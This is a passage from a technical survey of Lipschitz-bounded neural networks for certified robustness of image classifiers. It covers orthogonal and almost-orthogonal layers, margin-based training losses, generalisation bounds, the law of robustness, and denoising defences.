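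Their explanation is that an attacker exploits the local slope near an input, which may have little to do with the layer norms. They prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of zero. For example, max(0, −K·max(0, Kx)) is zero for every x, however large K is. They also prove that, if the classes are far enough apart, a network can have perfect robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant. Such a network is steep only in places that no image within the perturbation budget reaches.

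Both results are sound, but a certificate depends on what the defender can prove about a network, not only on what is true of it. A network's output might barely change around every photograph even if its layer norms are enormous, but a certificate computed in one pass through the network needs a small, known global Lipschitz bound.

The experiments also don't account for the margin, which can shrink along with L when the weights do. A norm penalty that doesn't enlarge the margin relative to L need not move the decision boundary away from the data. Liang and Huang did test one network with orthogonal layers, from Li and co-workers. It kept only 8.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks. But those perturbations can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, while researchers usually certify such networks on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 changes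 between 0.14 and 0.42.

### Building the bound into the layer

A stricter approach rules out steep layers. The optimiser adjusts a matrix θ of free parameters, and the layer applies W = Φ(θ), where the map Φ produces a matrix with spectral norm at most 1 for any θ. The network is then 1-Lipschitz however training goes. For dense layers, in which every output depends on every input, the defender can compute Φ(θ) once after training and store it, so predictions take no longer than usual.

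Spectral normalisation, introduced by Miyato et al., divides a layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value. It has two weaknesses as a basis for certificates. Power iteration can underestimate this value, so the normalised matrix can have a norm slightly above 1. Dividing also shrinks every other singular value. For example, diag(2, 0.1) becomes diag(1, 0.05), which nearly erases the second coordinate. After many such layers, little of the difference between two inputs remains to produce a margin.

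The Cayley transform makes the matrix exactly orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter (2021) brought it to this problem. Start from any square matrix θ and form A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Then

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

I + A is always invertible, because the eigenvalues of a real skew-symmetric matrix are imaginary and so none can equal −1. W is orthogonal because Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) and the factors I + A and I − A commute, so WᵀW simplifies to I. In two dimensions, if the off-diagonal entries of A are a and −a, W is a rotation through an angle of 2·arctan(a), which is a quarter turn when a = 1. A half turn would need an infinite a because, as Luo and colleagues note, the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1.

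Skew-orthogonal layers instead use the matrix exponential, W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, which is also orthogonal for any skew-symmetric A. The exponential can produce every rotation, including a rotation by 180°.

Almost-orthogonal layers, or AOL, avoid both the inverse and the infinite series. Prach and Lampert (2022) rescale each column of θ:

W = θD^(−1/2), where D is diagonal and Dᵢ = Σⱼ |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ|.

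The proof that W is 1-Lipschitz takes one line. For any vector y,

‖θy‖² = Σᵢⱼ (θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ·yᵢyⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ|·(yᵢ² + yⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ Dᵢyᵢ²,

and for y = D^(−1/2)x the right side is ‖x‖². When the columns of θ are already perpendicular to one another, the result is orthogonal. So diag(2, 0.1) becomes the identity, where spectral normalisation gave diag(1, 0.05). When the columns overlap, the layer shrinks some directions more than it has to, which is why the layers are only almost orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report that such layers nevertheless come close to orthogonality by the end of training.

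Residual layers need a different construction. They add their input to their output, which makes deep networks easier to train, but an ordinary residual layer x + f(x) can have a constant as high as 1 + L_f. The SLL layer of Araujo and co-workers (2023) keeps the constant at 1 by subtracting a carefully scaled correction:

f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹·ReLU(θᵀx + b),

with D as before. To see why this works, compare two inputs that differ by Δ. Let aᵢ be the difference entering neuron i and sᵢ the difference leaving it. Expanding the square and applying the AOL inequality to the last term gives

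‖Δ − 2θD⁻¹s‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − 4 Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − sᵢ)/Dᵢ.

For a ReLU, each sᵢ(aᵢ − sᵢ) is at least zero, as in LipSDP, so the two outputs are never further apart than the two inputs. CPL, an earlier layer of this kind, uses the squared spectral norm of θ in place of D.

### Why convolutions are harder

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide one small kernel of weights across the whole image. A convolution is also a linear map, but for 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid its matrix has about 4.3 billion entries, all built from the 36,864 weights of a 3 × 3 kernel. Inverting this matrix at every training step is infeasible, and the inverse would not generally be a convolution with a small kernel. Flattening the kernel into an ordinary matrix and making that matrix orthogonal does not solve the problem. Liang and Huang point out that the norm of the flattened kernel, which the original spectral normalisation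 used, is not the norm of the convolution.

If the image wraps around at its edges, the Fourier transform breaks the large matrix into smaller blocks, one for each spatial frequency. In the example, that leaves 1,024 complex matrices of size 64 × 64, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of them has a spectral norm of at most 1. The defender can apply the Cayley transform to every block. But Brau and colleagues explain that the resulting kernel is generally as large as the image, so the layer must work in the frequency domain, performing a forward and an inverse Fourier transform on every input, even after training. Hu and colleagues add that complex arithmetic prevents these layers from fully using hardware built for low-precision numbers.

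Other methods, such as skew-orthogonal convolutions and AOL, work directly with the kernel. Skew-orthogonal convolutions truncate the exponential series and recompute it for each input, so the result cannot be stored and each extra term adds computation. AOL is easier to extend to convolutions because its sums can run over the kernel's channels and positions, but it does not guarantee exact orthogonality.

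### Moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

All of these maps are part of the network, so training has to compute and differentiate them at every step. LipNeXt drops the maps and instead starts with orthogonal matrices and uses an update rule that keeps them orthogonal.

An ordinary gradient step moves in a straight line, and a straight line leaves the set of orthogonal matrices just as it leaves the surface of a sphere. The update therefore discards the part of the gradient that points off the set and follows a curve within it. In its basic form, with gradient G and learning rate η, it is

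X ← X·exp(−η·½(XᵀG − GᵀX)).

The matrix in the exponent is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal too. Mathematicians have long known this technique, but Hu and colleagues believe they are the first to use it for certified robustness.

Computing the full matrix exponential at every update would be slow. A short series is accurate when the exponent A is small, and the small learning rates that large networks need tend to make it small. Hu and colleagues use I + A + A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, add a term or two for larger exponents, and compute the full exponential only when the norm is 1 or more. The shortest series departs from exact orthogonality by A⁴/4, which is less than two parts in a million when the norm is below 0.05. Because these errors accumulate over a long training run, the researchers replace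 each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch (a full pass through the training data). They also steady training by periodically going back several steps and taking half of the combined update. Leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point.

This method works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. Its design is based on a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel at a time, on images that wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign.

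A distance-preserving kernel can have only one non-zero entry, because its inner product with every shifted copy of itself must be zero. If it had two or more non-zero entries, shifting a copy until its first non-zero entry lined up with the original's last would make the inner product equal to the product of those two entries, which is not zero. This argument assumes that the kernel is small compared with the image, a condition missing from the published theorem. On an image three pixels wide, the kernel (2, 2, −1)/3 also preserves distances, because the shifted copies wrap around and overlap the original at both ends. The theorem holds for images and kernels of ordinary size.

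LipNeXt spreads information across the image by shifting channels over many blocks, with no spatial weights to learn. In each block, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels, a quarter of them move by one pixel (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and another orthogonal matrix mixes the channels again. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2% without the shifts, and to 79.0% when every channel was shifted. Shifting every channel may reduce accuracy because the network then loses information about position. Learned position markers help with this and let the network distinguish real neighbouring pixels from those that have wrapped around the edge.

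These simple operations allowed Hu and colleagues to train networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier systems had at most 32 million. They trained in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Brau and colleagues caution that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not just the final certification step.

### What ReLU loses under a norm constraint

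The activation function determines what a network can compute once its weights are bounded. The standard ReLU does badly, as Anil, Lucas and Grosse showed in 2019 with the absolute value |x|. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and an unconstrained ReLU network computes it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). But the first layer, which turns x into (x, −x), and the second, which adds the two results, each have a spectral norm of √2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 leaves |x|/2, which halves the slope and therefore the margin.

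No other choice of weights avoids the loss. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. To reproduce |x| with layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1, a network cannot reduce the slope at any layer. A ReLU reduces the slope whenever it sets a changing value to zero, so every neuron whose input changes must stay switched on over the whole range of x. The ReLUs then have no effect, and the network can only compute a straight line.

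GroupSort, the replacement that Anil and co-workers proposed, divides the values in a layer into small groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so no slope is lost. With groups of two, the absolute value takes three steps, each with constant 1:

x → (x, −x)/√2 → (|x|, −|x|)/√2 → |x|.

The last step subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2. Anil and co-workers proved that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function as closely as desired. The proof relies on these networks being able to form the maximum and minimum of any two functions they can represent. However, the proof measures distance in the ℓ∞ norm, and Brau and colleagues warn that the result does not immediately carry over to the ℓ2 norm used in most certificates.

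LipNeXt uses an even simpler activation, which takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged. It exactly reproduces GroupSort with groups of two when applied to half the channels, with an orthogonal matrix before and after it. Hu and colleagues got slightly better results by applying it to three quarters of the channels.

In 2025 Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set, even when they use ReLU. The SLL layer gives an idea of why the residual connection matters. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2·max(0, x), which is −|x|. The ReLU term is flat for negative x, but the residual connection adds x, so the layer still has slope 1 there. The 2025 theorem, like the one for GroupSort, covers functions with a single output. Brau and colleagues know of no proof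 for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier with ten scores.

### Training for margin

A 1-Lipschitz network trained with an ordinary loss can have correct but nearly useless certificates, because nothing in training has pushed its margins up. Margin is a sensible training target once L is fixed, because the network can't raise it just by scaling up its scores, as an unconstrained network can, and has to move the decision boundary away from the data.

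Certifying a budget ε requires a margin greater than √2·L·ε. A hinge loss penalises any shortfall directly. Alternatively, training can subtract √2·L·ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss, as in the Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues, so that the correct class must outscore the others by at least that much. A later version adds a temperature that trades clean accuracy for larger radii.

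GloRo, from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), turns certification into an extra class. If the top class is y, the extra class has the score

max over j ≠ y of F_j(x) + √2·L·ε,

and stands for "not certified". Take the photograph from the last section, with scores of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.3 for "dog" and L = 1. At ε = 0.3 the extra class scores 1.72, so "cat" wins and the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.6 it scores 2.15 and wins. The changeover comes at 0.495, the certified radius. Ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged set of classes then rewards predictions that are both correct and certified.

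EMMA, a later loss from Hu, Zou and co-workers (2023) that LipNeXt also uses, adjusts the required margin for each image according to the closest rival class. A photograph of a cat might pass for a dog but never for a lorry, so there is little point in requiring the same separation from both.

Margins are also limited because two photographs that the network labels differently cannot have certified radii that add up to more than the distance between them. Otherwise, some image between the two would need both labels. A large radius for one can therefore leave less for the other. The logit-annealing loss, which Lai and co-workers introduced in 2025 with a network called BRONet, reduces the reward for margin on images whose margins already comfortably exceed the target. Training can then use the network's limited capacity for images that are not yet certified.

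### The problem of attention

Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models and many vision systems, fit poorly into this scheme. They process an input as a sequence of vectors, or tokens. Standard attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, using weights that depend on products between tokens. Changing one token therefore changes both the weights and the values they multiply, and the effect grows with the size of the other tokens.

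Three one-dimensional tokens, 0, K and −K, are enough to show that no single Lipschitz constant covers all inputs to dot-product attention. With all weight matrices set to 1, attention gives the three tokens equal weight when it updates the first, so the output for that token is 0. If the first token moves slightly, the weights shift towards K or −K, and the output changes by about (2K² + 1)/3 times that amount. This factor is 1 for K = 1, about 67 for K = 10 and about 6,667 for K = 100, and it grows without limit as K increases. Restricting the tokens to a bounded range gives a finite constant, but it grows rapidly with the range.

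Several groups have changed attention to obtain a Lipschitz bound. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) based the attention weights on the distance between tokens instead of their product, but the resulting bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer, from Qi and co-workers (2023), uses a scaled cosine similarity, which cannot grow with the length of the token vectors. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides by a token's spread and so amplifies changes without limit as that spread approaches zero. Brau and colleagues conclude that these designs have done more for stable training than for certification, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt keeps the transformer's general layout but replaces attention with shifts that move information between positions.

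## Why smoothness should carry over to unseen data

A bound on a network's Lipschitz constant L holds for every input, including unseen ones. But a useful certificate also needs a correct prediction with a large margin, and training encourages these only on the training images. A network with L = 1 could have wide margins on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and still mislabel new ones. Several theorems link L to the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. This suggests that smoothness might improve accuracy on new images as well as resistance to attack.

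### Covering the space of images

Suppose moving an input changes the loss by at most L times the distance moved, and every new input lies within distance r of some training input. The loss at the new input is then at most L·r above the loss at that training input. This follows only if nearby inputs share a label, because the loss also depends on the correct label.

How small r can be depends on the number of dimensions. If the unit cube is divided into smaller cubes with sides of 1/2, a training set needs an example in each one to come close to every possible input. There are 4 of these smaller cubes in two dimensions, 1,024 in ten, and 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits, in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

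Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, turned this idea into a theorem. They minimise the average training loss plus λ times the Lipschitz constant. As the number n of training examples grows, the minimising function converges, wherever there are data, to the minimiser of the same objective with the loss averaged over the whole data distribution. The theorem assumes that the data fill a smooth m-dimensional surface in pixel space and that the loss is Lipschitz and strictly convex. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't meet these conditions on the loss, but a slightly modified version does.

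The main step bounds the difference between a sample average and the true average for all L-Lipschitz functions at once. Within a cube of side h, such a function varies by at most about L·h. The sample average can therefore be wrong by about that much, plus an error because the share of samples in each cube differs from the true share. Smaller cubes reduce the variation but contain fewer samples, which makes the shares less reliable. Balancing the two gives an error of order

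L·(log n / n)^(1/(m+2)).

Finlay and colleagues note that a longer proof improves the exponent to 1/m.

The proof does not involve layers, so the bound does not depend on the network's depth, whereas many older bounds grow exponentially with it. However, the theorem concerns the exact minimiser and the true Lipschitz constant, and neither is available during training. Finlay and colleagues instead penalised the largest gradient in each batch of training images in experiments. The steepest slope they found at test images was at most 14, while the product of weight norms was between 10¹² and 10²³. The true constant lies somewhere between these figures, so it is unclear what value of L to use in the bound.

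The dependence on dimension is a bigger problem. If images filled all of pixel space, m would equal d, and even the best exponent would give a factor of n^(−1/d). For CIFAR-10 this is 50,000^(−1/3072), or about 0.996. A single image gives a factor of 1, so the other 49,999 improve the guarantee by only 0.4%, which leaves the bound vacuous.

Photographs probably occupy far fewer dimensions, since almost all random pixel patterns look like static. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites estimates of slightly over 10 dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. With 50,000 examples, the factor would be 0.34 for m = 10 and 0.76 for m = 40. Halving it would take about a thousand times as many examples for m = 10 and about a trillion times as many for m = 40. The covering argument may therefore be of some use for handwritten digits, but it is of very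 little use for photographs.

The CIFAR-10 experiments don't clearly support the theorem's mechanism either. An undefended network had a test error of 4.07%. A mild penalty on the average slope lowered this to 3.58%. Adding a penalty on the largest slope, the quantity in the theorem, cut the largest slope at test images from 5.22 to 2.14 but raised the test error to 4.13%. Stronger penalties raised the error to between 5% and 6%.

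### Counting networks instead of images

Another approach counts how many distinguishable networks have weights of a given size, which avoids covering the space of images. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, derived the best-known bound of this kind. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and following the version in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), the error rate on new inputs is at most the share of training inputs with a margin below γ, plus

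(B / (γ√n)) · Πᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖ · (Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

B is the largest length of an input, γ is a margin threshold, and ‖Wᵢ‖ is the spectral norm of layer i. ‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the matrix's rows. Its ratio to the spectral norm reflects how many directions the layer uses. The ratio is 1 for a matrix with a single non-zero row and 256 for an orthogonal matrix with 256 rows. The number of pixels no longer appears in the exponent. If the norms and margins stay fixed, quadrupling the number of examples halves this term.

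The product of spectral norms is the usual upper bound on L, so the margin enters the formula only as γ divided by a Lipschitz bound. This division is necessary, as it is in a certificate, because scaling up the scores enlarges every margin without changing any prediction. If the bound used the margin alone, scaling could push it towards zero for any network that fits its training data, however badly the network does on new data.

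The margin divided by the product of norms is the certified radius from the product bound, up to a factor of √2. So, according to this theory, enlarging the certified radii of the training images also improves the guarantee for new images.

The guarantee is far too weak to use. A CIFAR-10 image can have a length of up to about 55. For a network with eight orthogonal layers of width 256, the extra term would be well over 1,000 even if every training margin were 1, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The guarantee is even weaker for ordinary networks because their layers' spectral norms multiply. Twenty layers with a norm of 2 multiply the term by about a million.

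A loose bound could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly, with smaller values for those that generalise better. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) tested this in a large set of experiments and found that most measures based on spectral norms tended to be larger for networks that generalised better. One reason is that adding randomness to training, a common form of regularisation, can increase the norms. Spectral and Frobenius norms also did consistently worse than other measures in *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021), particularly on CIFAR-10. For test data from a different source than the training data, *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (2022) reports that the correlation with generalisation was often zero or in the wrong direction. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*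 (2026) still includes spectral products and sums among its candidate measures.

The benefit of better norms may also be limited. Bartlett and colleagues' bound is a uniform convergence bound, meaning it holds for every network in a class at once. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) constructs settings in which even the tightest possible bound of this type is vacuous.

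An upper bound can be correct and still rank networks badly, so none of this shows that the bound is false. The correlations also come from networks whose norms were free to vary. In networks built from orthogonal layers, every spectral norm is 1, so the networks differ mainly in their margins. The correlations don't show whether those margins predict test error.

### The price of fitting noise smoothly

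Finlay and colleagues also tried their penalty on a synthetic problem in which 10% of the labels were wrong. The smooth solution gave the mislabelled points their correct labels. A function can match an isolated wrong label only with a steep spike, which the penalty discourages.

Large networks trained without such a penalty often fit every label, including the wrong ones. Bubeck and Sellke asked how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy labels while staying smooth. In their setting, each label y is a number between −1 and 1, and the noise level σ² is the average squared error of the best possible prediction of y from x. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the examples in the most-cited data sets are mislabelled. If labels are 1 or −1 and 3.3% of them flip at random, σ² is about 0.13. A model whose average squared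 error on the training data is below 0.13 has fitted some of the noise.

Take a class of models with p parameters, trained on n examples with d dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every model in the class with a training error of at most σ² − ε has

L ≥ (ε/σ)·√(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, the assumption that any L-Lipschitz function f is nearly constant across the data:

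P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. Points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 satisfy this. With L = 1 and d = 3,072, the function typically strays from its average by only about 0.02. The cause is the same √d effect that makes random noise so much weaker than an attack.

To sketch the proof, suppose each label is independently equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the model must match every label exactly. The average of f is at least 1 away from one of these two values. By isoperimetry, f takes that value at a random input with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half the examples have that label, so a function chosen in advance fits them all with probability about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. If the class contains N functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times as large. A class with p parameters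 behaves like a finite one with log N about p, because nearby parameter settings give nearly identical functions. A fit is therefore unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the law.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 1.5 × 10⁸. Taken at face value, the bound implies that a model with 50,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of order √d, or about 55, to fit noisy labels. Reaching a constant of order 1 would take about 150 million parameters.

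### Why 150 million is not a prediction

The formal theorem has large constants. Even in the simplest case, it requires nε² to be at least 10⁴·ln(8/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that takes about five million examples, a hundred times as many as CIFAR-10 has.

Photographs also don't satisfy isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions, because overall brightness, suitably scaled, is a 1-Lipschitz function of the pixels and varies a great deal between photographs. The theorem allows mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, but more components require more examples. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension in place of d. If that dimension were 40, nd for CIFAR-10 would be only two million.

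Units also matter, because the law assumes inputs with a length of about 1. If the images have a length of 20 in pixel units, a network that is 1-Lipschitz in those units has a Lipschitz constant of 20 in the law's units. The threshold then falls by a factor of 400, from 150 million parameters to about 400,000.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments in which Mądry and colleagues trained MNIST networks of different sizes to resist attacks. Accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law suggests one to ten million parameters. For ImageNet, similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The law concerns training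 error and ℓ2 smoothness, whereas the experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

Even if the parameter threshold were precise, exceeding it would be necessary for a smooth fit but wouldn't guarantee one. A larger network can represent more steep functions as well as more smooth ones, and an ordinary loss doesn't favour the smooth ones. LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters, well above 150 million, but its smoothness comes from its orthogonal layers.

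A smooth fit can also be useless on new data. To show that about nd parameters can be enough for a smooth fit, Bubeck and Sellke build a function from bumps, one centred on each training input. Each bump's height equals the input's label, and the bump falls to zero within distance 1. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always more than 1 apart, so each bump is zero at every other training input. The function is smooth and matches every label. But a new random point is also almost always more than 1 away from every training input, so the function gives it a score of zero.

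The law doesn't apply if a defender stops training before the error falls below the noise level. Compressing a large network into a small one doesn't avoid the law, because this improves the bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the large network's size. The law also requires some limit on the weights. Without one, a single parameter with an enormous range could index a huge set of functions, so the number of parameters wouldn't limit how many functions the model could represent.

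The same proof also shows that, under isoperimetry, the generalisation gap for a class of L-Lipschitz models is at most of order L·√(p/(nd)), plus terms that shrink as 1/√n. A smaller L reduces this bound, and a higher dimension helps instead of hurting. For CIFAR-10, with a million parameters and L = 1, the main term is about 0.08. But if the images have a length of 20, the main term for a network that is 1-Lipschitz in pixel units is about 1.6, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

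### Dropping the assumption about the data

Wu and colleagues removed isoperimetry and required only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. A Lipschitz function can then vary much more across the data, and the factor of √d disappears:

L ≥ (ε/32)·√(n/p), up to logarithms.

This no longer rules out a smooth fit with about n parameters, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The gap between 50,000 and 150 million depends entirely on the assumed distribution of images. Wu and colleagues also stress that having enough parameters is necessary but not sufficient.

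They proved a further bound that holds however many parameters the model has. Fitting below the noise level requires L to be at least of order ε·n^(1/d), because more examples in the same space lie closer together, and noise can give close neighbours different labels. Wu and colleagues call this the curse of big data. The bound is too weak to matter in practice for CIFAR-10, where n^(1/d) is 1.004. The theorem's lower bound on L is that number divided by at least 96 and multiplied by at most ε/8, so the required constant is below 0.001 for ε = 0.1.

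Another of their theorems bears directly on the covering argument. For any method that learns L-Lipschitz functions, there is a data distribution on which it needs at least

½·(2L/(1 − 2ε))^d

examples to bring its average test error within ε of the noise level, for ε up to 1/4. With L = 1 and ε = 1/4, this is about 520,000 examples in 10 dimensions and 6 × 10²³ in 40. The exponential appetite for data is therefore not a flaw in the covering proof. Smoothness alone can't avoid it, so any successful learner must be exploiting some further structure in the images.

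### From smooth fits to accuracy under attack

The law concerns training error, but a defender cares about error on new inputs under attack. Bubeck and Sellke described the connection between the two as an open problem, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. It defines the robust loss at an input as the largest squared error within distance ρ of that input.

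If a model is L-Lipschitz, an attack of size ρ moves its output by at most Lρ. For a model with a training error of σ² − ε, the robust training loss is therefore at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)². On new data, the robust loss is at least the ordinary loss, which can't be below σ². The robust generalisation gap is then at least

σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)².

Suppose σ² is 0.128, as with 3.3% flipped labels, and the training error is 0.028. With L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is at most 0.071 on the training data but at least 0.128 on new data. Smoothness limits how much perturbing the training examples can undo the model's fit to memorised noise, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

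More and colleagues also show that the largest and smallest values of an L-Lipschitz function within distance ρ of x are themselves L-Lipschitz functions of x. The worst squared error occurs at one of these two extremes, so the robust loss is the larger of two ordinary losses. Its Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise, is therefore at most twice that of the ordinary loss. For smooth models, allowing for an attacker thus worsens generalisation guarantees based on this measure by only a constant factor.

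They then restrict the analysis to models with a small robust loss and find a lower bound on L that depends on ρ. They interpret this as a change in how L must scale. But for a fixed ρ, the new bound levels off at (σ − √(σ² − ε))/ρ as n grows. Wu and colleagues' bound covers the same models and keeps growing, so the change seems to come from the method of proof, not the models. The results are purely theoretical and concern squared loss, while most classifiers use cross-entropy.

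### Which steps hold for photographs

A Lipschitz bound guarantees that an image close enough to a correctly classified training photograph gets the same label. For a CIFAR-10 image, the radius of about 0.5 from the earlier example allows a typical change of only two or three of the 255 brightness steps in each pixel value. The guarantee therefore covers near-duplicates of a training photograph of a cat, but not a photograph of a different cat.

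Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz bound is also valid for photographs, because the rescaling argument doesn't depend on the data. The numerical guarantees built on this ratio don't apply to them. Image collections contain label noise, so the question behind Bubeck and Sellke's law is relevant, but the law's √d factor depends on an assumption that photographs don't satisfy in full pixel space.

A defender can do without these theorems by measuring certified accuracy on photographs kept out of training. The certificates don't depend on the training images. With 10,000 test images, the sampling uncertainty is about ±1 percentage point, whatever the dimension, provided future photographs come from the same source.

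## The case for denoising the input

A Lipschitz bound limits a classifier's response in every direction of pixel space, although photographs vary along only a small share of those directions. Advocates of denoising argue that natural images occupy a tiny part of the space, that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image out of it, and that the classifier then fails because it was trained on nothing similar. If so, a model of natural images could move the input back without any change to the classifier.

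Meng and Chen (2017) argue in *MagNet* that natural inputs lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that adversarial examples almost always lie off it. An input far from the manifold, such as a picture with no digit in it, misleads a digit classifier because the classifier has to name some digit. An input just off the manifold misleads it if the classifier generalises badly there.

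On this view, a defender can train the denoiser on clean images alone, without guessing the attack, and put it in front of any classifier. Adversarial training lacks this generality, and its protection can be narrow. In CIFAR-10 measurements that Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) cite in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, but only 19.2% against ℓ2 changes of length 1 and 4.8% against an attack that slightly warps the image. A network trained on warped images kept 53.9% against warping but only 0.1% against the ℓ∞ attack.

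### Whether attacked images leave the data

The manifold claim is partly true by definition. Meng and Chen call an input adversarial only if it does not occur naturally, so a misclassified natural photograph counts as an ordinary error. Experiments are needed to show whether a perturbation too faint to see makes a photograph measurably less natural.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested it with PixelCNN, a generative model that gives each pixel value a probability based on the values before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives a probability for the whole image. They trained the model only on clean CIFAR-10 images, then ranked the probability of each new image among those of the training images. If only 500 of 50,000 training images are as improbable as the new one, the p-value (the chance of a rank that low for an image from the same source) is about 0.01. Clean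 test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The p-values of attacked images clearly did not follow this pattern, even though no pixel value had changed by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

Random noise of the same maximum size also pushed images out of the training distribution, but it reduced accuracy only slightly. Song and colleagues' classifier got 92% of clean images right, 87% of the noisy ones and none of those from the strongest attack. Leaving the training distribution is therefore not enough to cause an error. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias that many networks share. It also follows from the √d argument, because random noise rarely points towards a decision boundary.

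The experiment supports a weaker claim than the manifold argument makes. Common attacks leave a trace that a model of images can detect, so removing it may help. But those attacks targeted only the classifier, without any constraint to keep the image probable. PixelCNN was also much better at detecting changes that lowered an image's probability than changes that raised it.

### What a denoiser learns

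Suppose a defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a clean image x to get a noisy image x̃, then trains a denoiser D to minimise the average of ‖D(x̃) − x‖². Many clean images could have produced the same x̃, so the optimal D outputs their average, weighted by how likely each one is given x̃.

This average has a simple form. The density p of noisy images is an average of Gaussian bumps, one around each clean image, with heights proportional to exp(−‖x̃ − x‖²/(2σ²)). The gradient of a bump at x̃ is (x − x̃)/σ² times its height. Averaging these gradients and dividing by p(x̃) gives

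∇log p(x̃) = (average of x given x̃ − x̃)/σ²,

and so the best denoiser is

D(x̃) = x̃ + σ²∇log p(x̃).

The denoiser moves the input along the gradient of the log-density, towards more probable images. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, trace the link between denoising and this gradient to Vincent (2011), whose result covered denoisers of a particular form. They prove that, as the noise shrinks, any sufficiently flexible denoiser trained on enough data recovers this gradient for the clean density.

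The formula computes the correction from the data distribution alone, without using class labels, a classifier or an attack, so one denoiser can serve many classifiers.

An example on a line shows what the correction does. Let the clean data form two equally common clusters, one at −1 and one at 1, each so narrow that it is effectively a point. The formula then becomes

D(x̃) = tanh(x̃/σ²).

With σ = 0.25, the denoiser maps 0.1 to 0.92 and −0.1 to −0.92, moving each input most of the way to the nearer cluster. An input of exactly 0 stays where it is because it is equally far from both clusters.

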